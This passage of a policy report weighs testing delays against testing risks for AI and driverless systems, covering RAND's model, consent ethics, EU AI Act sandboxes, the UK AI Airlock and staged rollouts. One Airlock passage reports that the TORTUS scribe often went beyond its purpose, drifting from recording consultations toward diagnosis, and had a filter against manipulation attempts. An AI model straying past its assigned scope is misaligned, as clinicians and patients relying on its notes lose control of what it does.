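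Each month of the pilot also prevents fewer injuries than the one before. On the original figures, the first month is expected to prevent about 113 injuries, the second 49 and the third 21. Since each month of delay is expected to cause 25, the company should stop the pilot after a little over two months, even though the full three months would be better than no pilot. Waiting for a committee to meet prevents injuries only if the committee finds a problem.

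The calculation can't determine whether the chance of a flaw is 5% or 20%, and here the decision to run the pilot depends on which figure is used. A developer eager to sell has a reason to guess low, and a hospital that might have to pay compensation has a reason to guess high. To do the calculation, they at least have to state their guesses.

### RAND's cost of waiting

In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) use a more detailed model to study how safe driverless cars should be before people can buy them. It estimates yearly road deaths with and without such cars. Users set the inputs, including how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve and how soon they replace ordinary cars. The model's estimates show what would happen if those assumptions were true, but it doesn't predict the inputs themselves.

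Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios to compare three rules, which allowed sales of self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Over about 15 years, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly every scenario, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over about 30 years, it never saved fewer. The difference ranged from almost nothing to more than half a million lives.

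In a RAND example, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If they go on sale only in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, they save 580,000 lives by 2070. The early cars save more mainly because they have 20 extra years to replace human drivers.

The study supports releasing cars before they are perfect, but not untested. It assumes regulators can tell when a car is 10% safer than a human driver, but showing even that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and stated that the company had no influence on the work.

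Self-driving cars may not need widespread use to improve quickly, although Kalra and Groves assumed that they learn mainly by driving and thought such rapid improvement implausible. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes was already clear after about 50 million driverless miles, less than 0.002% of the distance Americans drive in a year. This suggests that, at least on city streets, a fairly small fleet can become much less likely than human drivers to injure people well before a mass release. Delaying that release would then lead to fewer deaths than Kalra and Groves's model implies.

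Roads may also become safer without driverless cars. Bailey and Erickson's *Selling AI* (2019) argues that better vehicle technology, road design and regulation could bring deaths close to zero without AI. The American death rate per mile has fallen by almost two-thirds since 1976. Users can include such improvements in the RAND model, and the larger they are, the fewer lives an early release can save.

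Public anger could cancel the benefit of releasing cars early. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best standard probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. People seem to want much more than a 10% improvement. *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* cites a survey in which respondents expected driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. So far, though, the backlash has mostly hurt the company at fault. Cruise never resumed driverless service after its San Francisco crash, but Waymo was carrying the public in ten American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*).

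The total number of lives saved also doesn't show who is in danger. If a new car saved 20 passengers and killed 10 more pedestrians, deaths would fall by 10, but people who had never chosen to ride in it would be worse off. Koopman and Widen call for attention to this kind of risk transfer. They note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The area is also one of the city's busiest for emergency calls, which may explain much of the concentration.

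### Risk without consent

Some people reject this kind of arithmetic because they think it is wrong to endanger one person for the later benefit of others unless that person agrees. Medical research largely follows this principle. A hospital can't secretly enrol a patient in a dangerous trial, even if the results might save a hundred others.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that allowing cars slightly worse than human drivers might eventually save more lives if early use helped developers improve them. The principle counts most heavily against this suggestion, because the extra people killed in the first years would have died for the benefit of later road users. Releasing a car that is already 10% safer than human drivers is easier to defend, because the average person's risk falls from the start.

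Both sides of the debate over driverless cars compare them to medical treatments. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who likens the cars to a treatment so effective that researchers end the trial early because it would be wrong to keep withholding it. He also quotes a writer on driverless cars, who argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths, and that a drug company can't excuse deaths by saying that cancer patients die anyway.

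The comparison with drug trials is weaker than it sounds. Patients often die during trials of cancer drugs, so the relevant measure is whether more die with the drug than without it. But unlike pedestrians near a robotaxi, those patients agreed to take part. Independent monitors can also usually stop a drug trial, while a robotaxi company may be the first to examine its own crashes.

The main reply to the consent argument is that releasing a product without studying it also exposes people to risk, usually more of them and with less protection. If the medicines tool has the flaw, each person in the pilot has a 1 in 4,000 chance of injury over three months, while researchers watch for problems. Without a pilot, each of a million users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injury over the first year, perhaps with nobody watching for problems. Ordinary driving also endangers people who never agreed to it.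 *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues that if driverless cars prove much safer, at least some human driving may become hard to justify.

This reply is a good argument for requiring companies to study products before releasing them, but it doesn't excuse a trial that skips consent. A hospital can't justify deceiving its patients by pointing out that a technology company takes less care with its users.

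Respect for consent doesn't require a slow trial either. Patients need time to understand the risks and a real chance to refuse, but the months an application spends waiting for a meeting don't help them. For pedestrians, the closest substitute for consent is a public decision about where the cars may drive, with a condition that the cars must not increase the danger to people outside them, even if they would reduce total deaths.

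## What makes realistic tests faster without removing protection?

Regulators can safely speed up a realistic test by cutting waiting time and repeated paperwork while keeping consent, monitoring and the power to stop it. The EU's AI Act, for example, gives officials 30 days to answer a developer's request. Some American schemes go further and suspend certain rules during a test. Nobody seems to have published evidence that any such scheme has shortened a trial, although one in the UK revealed a weakness that artificial tests had missed. Developers and hospitals can also design tests to save time, for instance by running a silent trial while a committee considers the pilot.

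### The EU's 30-day route

Article 60 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lets a developer test a high-risk system on people before selling it. A company that wants to try a triage tool in an emergency department, for example, sends a plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products for safety. The plan covers the test's aims, methods, location, participants, length and monitoring. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved. In countries whose law doesn't recognise approval by silence, it has to wait for a decision.

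The company must also register the test in an EU database. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it tells the authority why.

Patients must agree before they take part. Article 61 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*) requires the company to explain the test's purpose, its length, and how patients can ask staff to reverse or ignore the software's decision. Patients can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. This consent is separate from any that data protection law requires. Police forces may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test does no harm to the people involved.

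Qualified staff have to oversee the test and be able to reverse or disregard what the system recommends. This is hard to achieve with a triage tool, because a nurse who overrules a low rating can't undo the harm to a man who has already waited three hours with a heart attack. The company would probably need a nurse to assess every patient independently. If a serious incident happens, the company must report it and remove the danger immediately. If it can't remove the danger, it must suspend or end the test. Inspectors may also visit unannounced.

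Approval by silence could let a dangerous test begin because an understaffed authority never read the plan. Officials can meet a deadline without relying on it, as the UK's MHRA has done since September 2023.

The 30 days also cover only one of the approvals a company needs. Ethics committees and hospitals still make their own decisions, and a company that wants to test in three countries has to apply to three authorities.

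### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU widened this route through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the formal name of the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 60 had covered only a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and emergency triage. It now also covers AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices. But the laws on testing those products still apply, so a company with a new X-ray tool must also follow the device rules, and Article 60 may add an approval instead of replacing one.

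The new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery. A country that allows them must write a framework for the tests and notify the European Commission before using it. Several countries can share a framework, which could help a company whose cars cross borders. The developer and the authority must agree on a plan, so silence does not count as approval.

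Most of Article 60's safeguards apply here too, but Article 60a doesn't require developers to register tests in the EU database. Unless countries add that requirement, outsiders may struggle to learn which tests are happening. Article 60a also drops the condition that staff can reverse the system's output, which makes sense for cars because a collision can't be undone.

The consent requirement remains, and it is hard to apply on a public road. The act defines a test subject as someone who participates in the test, which clearly includes a passenger. If it also includes a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car, no company could get everyone's consent. If it doesn't, some of the people most at risk have no right to refuse. Countries will have to address this question in their frameworks.

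### Few sandboxes and no count of tests

A developer can also test inside a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. The developer agrees on a plan with the authority, gets legal advice and receives a final report that can help it show compliance. If it follows the plan and the advice in good faith, it can't be fined under the act, but it remains liable for any harm. Developers can reuse personal data under Article 59 only in a sandbox. The Omnibus cut some paperwork by combining the plans for the sandbox and the real-world test in one document.

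Every EU country originally had until August 2026 to set up a sandbox, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, only one of the 27 countries had a working sandbox, according to *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). *AI regulatory sandboxes* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026) cites an August 2025 count of one working sandbox, in Spain, and five more under construction. The Commission's common rules for sandboxes were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026).

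Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes a German simulation that began in May 2025 and led to a final report in March 2026. The simulation covered two medical AI cases and produced a guide to the legal requirements. A separate EU-funded project had capacity for up to 90 cases between October 2025 and June 2026, though it may have run fewer.

It is too early to tell whether the 30-day limit saves any time. No official count of tests under Article 60 seems to be public. The wider testing rules have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, so a six-month test that started that day would still be running. Developers also have less reason to hurry because the Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to August 2028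 for AI in regulated products.

### The UK's AI Airlock

The MHRA has run a sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, since April 2024. The first round produced four case studies (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). For the second, the agency chose seven of 51 applicants after interviews (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). Applications closed in July 2025, testing started in December and January, and the last developers finished their analysis in April or May 2026.

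Only three of the seven tested their products. The other four took part in workshops where experts discussed invented situations. Even in those tests, the software ran separately from patients' care, so none was a pilot.

The most useful safety result came from TORTUS, software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. It had one filter to remove invented statements and another to block attempts to manipulate it into doing things outside its purpose. Both worked in artificial tests. In a silent trial, the filter for invented statements still worked, but the manipulation filter made no significant difference because real users weren't trying to manipulate the software.

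The silent trial also showed how often the software went beyond its purpose in ordinary use. Without filters, about 39% of real notes showed signs of this, such as moving from recording a consultation towards making a diagnosis. With filters, 20% did, which is still a lot. The filter for invented statements probably accounts for most of the improvement.

There is therefore some evidence that the Airlock can reveal weaknesses, but none that it saves time. An independent evaluation found that participants were pleased with the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts thought about six months of testing was too short and recommended six to 12 months. According to the MHRA, the government has since given the programme £3.6 million over three years. A third round has opened for applications.

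### Schemes that suspend rules

The Airlock gives developers advice but doesn't excuse them from the law, while Utah's agreements can excuse them from parts of it. Under a state law passed in 2024, a company can ask for lower penalties or relief from particular state rules for up to 12 months, with a possible extension. It has to show that it has the necessary expertise and money, and a plan to control the risks.

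In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software can issue renewals in that class without a doctor's prior approval. If the doctors found no dangerous renewals among the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That would be far too high for a medicine that can kill a patient who should have stopped taking it. The number of reviews should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

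In December 2025, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that help people manage conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The agency planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas. These manufacturers could offer their devices to some patients before the usual authorisation if they collected data on the results and shared it with the agency.

The UK government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025. It would temporarily change or suspend particular rules so that companies could test AI products under supervision. Officials could stop a test that became too dangerous. The lab is still a proposal, so there are no test results to assess.

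### Silent trials while the pilot waits

A hospital can shorten a project by seeking approval for the pilot while the silent trial is still running. For hospital prediction tools, the average silent trial and the average pilot together take 14.5 months. If approval takes three months, applying after the silent trial ends extends the total to 17.5 months. Applying three months before it ends avoids that delay. The committee reviewing the application can also see early results from the silent trial before it decides.

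The hospital still needs a legal basis for using patients' data in the silent trial, and it may also need ethics approval. The Health Research Authority's *Why we're engaging with the AI Airlock* describes how the programme is helping the authority think about when AI development becomes research. A clear answer would help hospitals know from the start which approvals to seek.

Silent trials could also be shorter if they ended after a set number of useful cases instead of a set number of months. A few dozen scans would probably have exposed the kidney-scan model's trouble with a new image format, but a model that predicts a rare complication would need far more patients.

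### Expanding in stages

Staged expansion starts with a few people and adds more only if the results are good enough. The developer and the committee agree beforehand on the size of each stage, the results needed to continue and the events that would stop the test. The committee can then approve all the stages at once, which avoids a new application for each stage.

Take the invented medicines tool from the previous section. Instead of giving it to 10,000 people for three months, the company could give it to 10,000 people for one month and 100,000 for the next, then to everyone if nobody is hurt. On the same assumptions about the tool's benefits and its possible flaw, the two plans compare as follows:

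| | 10,000 people for three months | 10,000 people for a month, then 100,000 for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Expected injuries during the test | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected injuries in the first year from a missed flaw | 16 | Under 0.1 |
| Injuries the tool would have prevented among people still waiting | 74 | 47 |
| Total | 91 | 48 |

The staged plan takes a month less and almost halves the total harm. It causes slightly more harm during the test but is much more likely to find the flaw, because it includes more people.

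Releasing the tool in stages works only if injuries appear quickly and someone connects them to the tool. If the flaw slowly damaged people's kidneys, the damage might go unnoticed in the first month, and the second stage would expose ten times as many people. A developer that expects slow harms needs longer stages, or blood tests that can reveal the damage early.

Stages also partly address the criticism that sandboxes test too few people to find rare harms. No affordable trial will reliably find a flaw that injures one person in a million, so developers still have to monitor their products after release.

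### One approval for many hospitals

A trial at several hospitals often has to wait for the slowest one to approve it. Suppose a trial needs ten hospitals, and each has a 90% chance of approving it within three months. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten approve it in time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the hospitals shared one review with the same 90% chance, the trial's chance would also be 90%.

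The United States already does this for some ethics reviews. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies that run at more than one American site have had to use a single ethics board. The rule doesn't remove each hospital's own checks on contracts, data or equipment, and similar checks caused much of the delay in England's chest-imaging programme.

Even without a shared approval, a trial can start at the first two or three hospitals that are ready and add the others later, which also makes expansion more gradual. Early results may then come mainly from well-organised hospitals, so the researchers should check that the tool works elsewhere before relying on those results.

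### Approving updates in advance

AI developers often want to change a model during a trial or soon after release. If every change needs a new review, they may keep using a worse version or test one that is out of date. A predetermined change control plan lets a regulator approve certain changes in advance. The plan sets out the permitted changes, the checks each one must pass, and how to return to the old version if something goes wrong.

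American law has let the FDA approve such plans since December 2022. Draft UK regulations published in 2026 would also allow them, but not for the lowest-risk devices or general laboratory tests.

NHS England worked out a detailed plan in the Airlock for software that summarises patients' hospital stays. The plan covers changes to the software's instructions and to the underlying language model. Staff check whether a new version invents or omits too much, and they can't introduce it if it does. They use the same measures to monitor the software once it is in use. The MHRA says these checks can't rely on a language model's grades alone and must also involve clinicians.

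It is hard to decide which changes are small enough for a plan like this. Panakeia, a company that makes cancer-detection software, improved its product without changing its purpose or risk class, but existing guidance didn't make clear whether the new version needed another review. The danger to patients may also increase without any change to the software, for example if a hospital stops asking a doctor to confirm each result from a skin cancer tool.

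A change plan could have helped the Boston team that switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 conversations. The team could have named the replacement in advance and tested it on those conversations before any patient used it. A plan is less useful when a vendor changes its model without notice, so hospitals also need contracts that require vendors to disclose changes.

### Could sandboxes become deregulation?

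Some people worry that the temporary exemptions granted in sandboxes could weaken the law with little debate. On 4 December 2026, EU countries agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all industries, which allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The European Parliamentary Research Service also warns that developers might choose the least strict sandbox.

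Whether an exemption is dangerous depends on what the rule was protecting. A company could submit one hazard list to 66 hospitals without removing any protection, but patients would lose an important one if the company could test on them without telling them. Regulators could help people judge this by publishing each rule they suspend, the harm it was meant to prevent and the safeguard that replaces it. Exemptions should also end automatically unless the results justify keeping them.

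A sandbox doesn't have to suspend any rules. Singapore's recent sandboxes give participants material support to try new AI systems, according to *Global AI sandboxes overview*.

Another criticism is that sandboxes favour companies that can afford lawyers. The Airlock's second round is some evidence against this, because 76% of applications came from very small or small companies and only 8% from large ones. The EU's draft rules would let small companies take part free while allowing authorities to charge larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. But small companies would still have to pay for the staff time a sandbox takes. Some Airlock participants complained about the paperwork, and some felt that the people who knew the regulations best had dominated the workshops.

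The Airlock also turned away 44 of its 51 applicants. The rejected companies benefit only if the regulator turns the programme's findings into guidance that everyone can use. The MHRA has passed the findings to a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare (MHRA, *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI*, 2025). The commission's recommendations were due in 2026.
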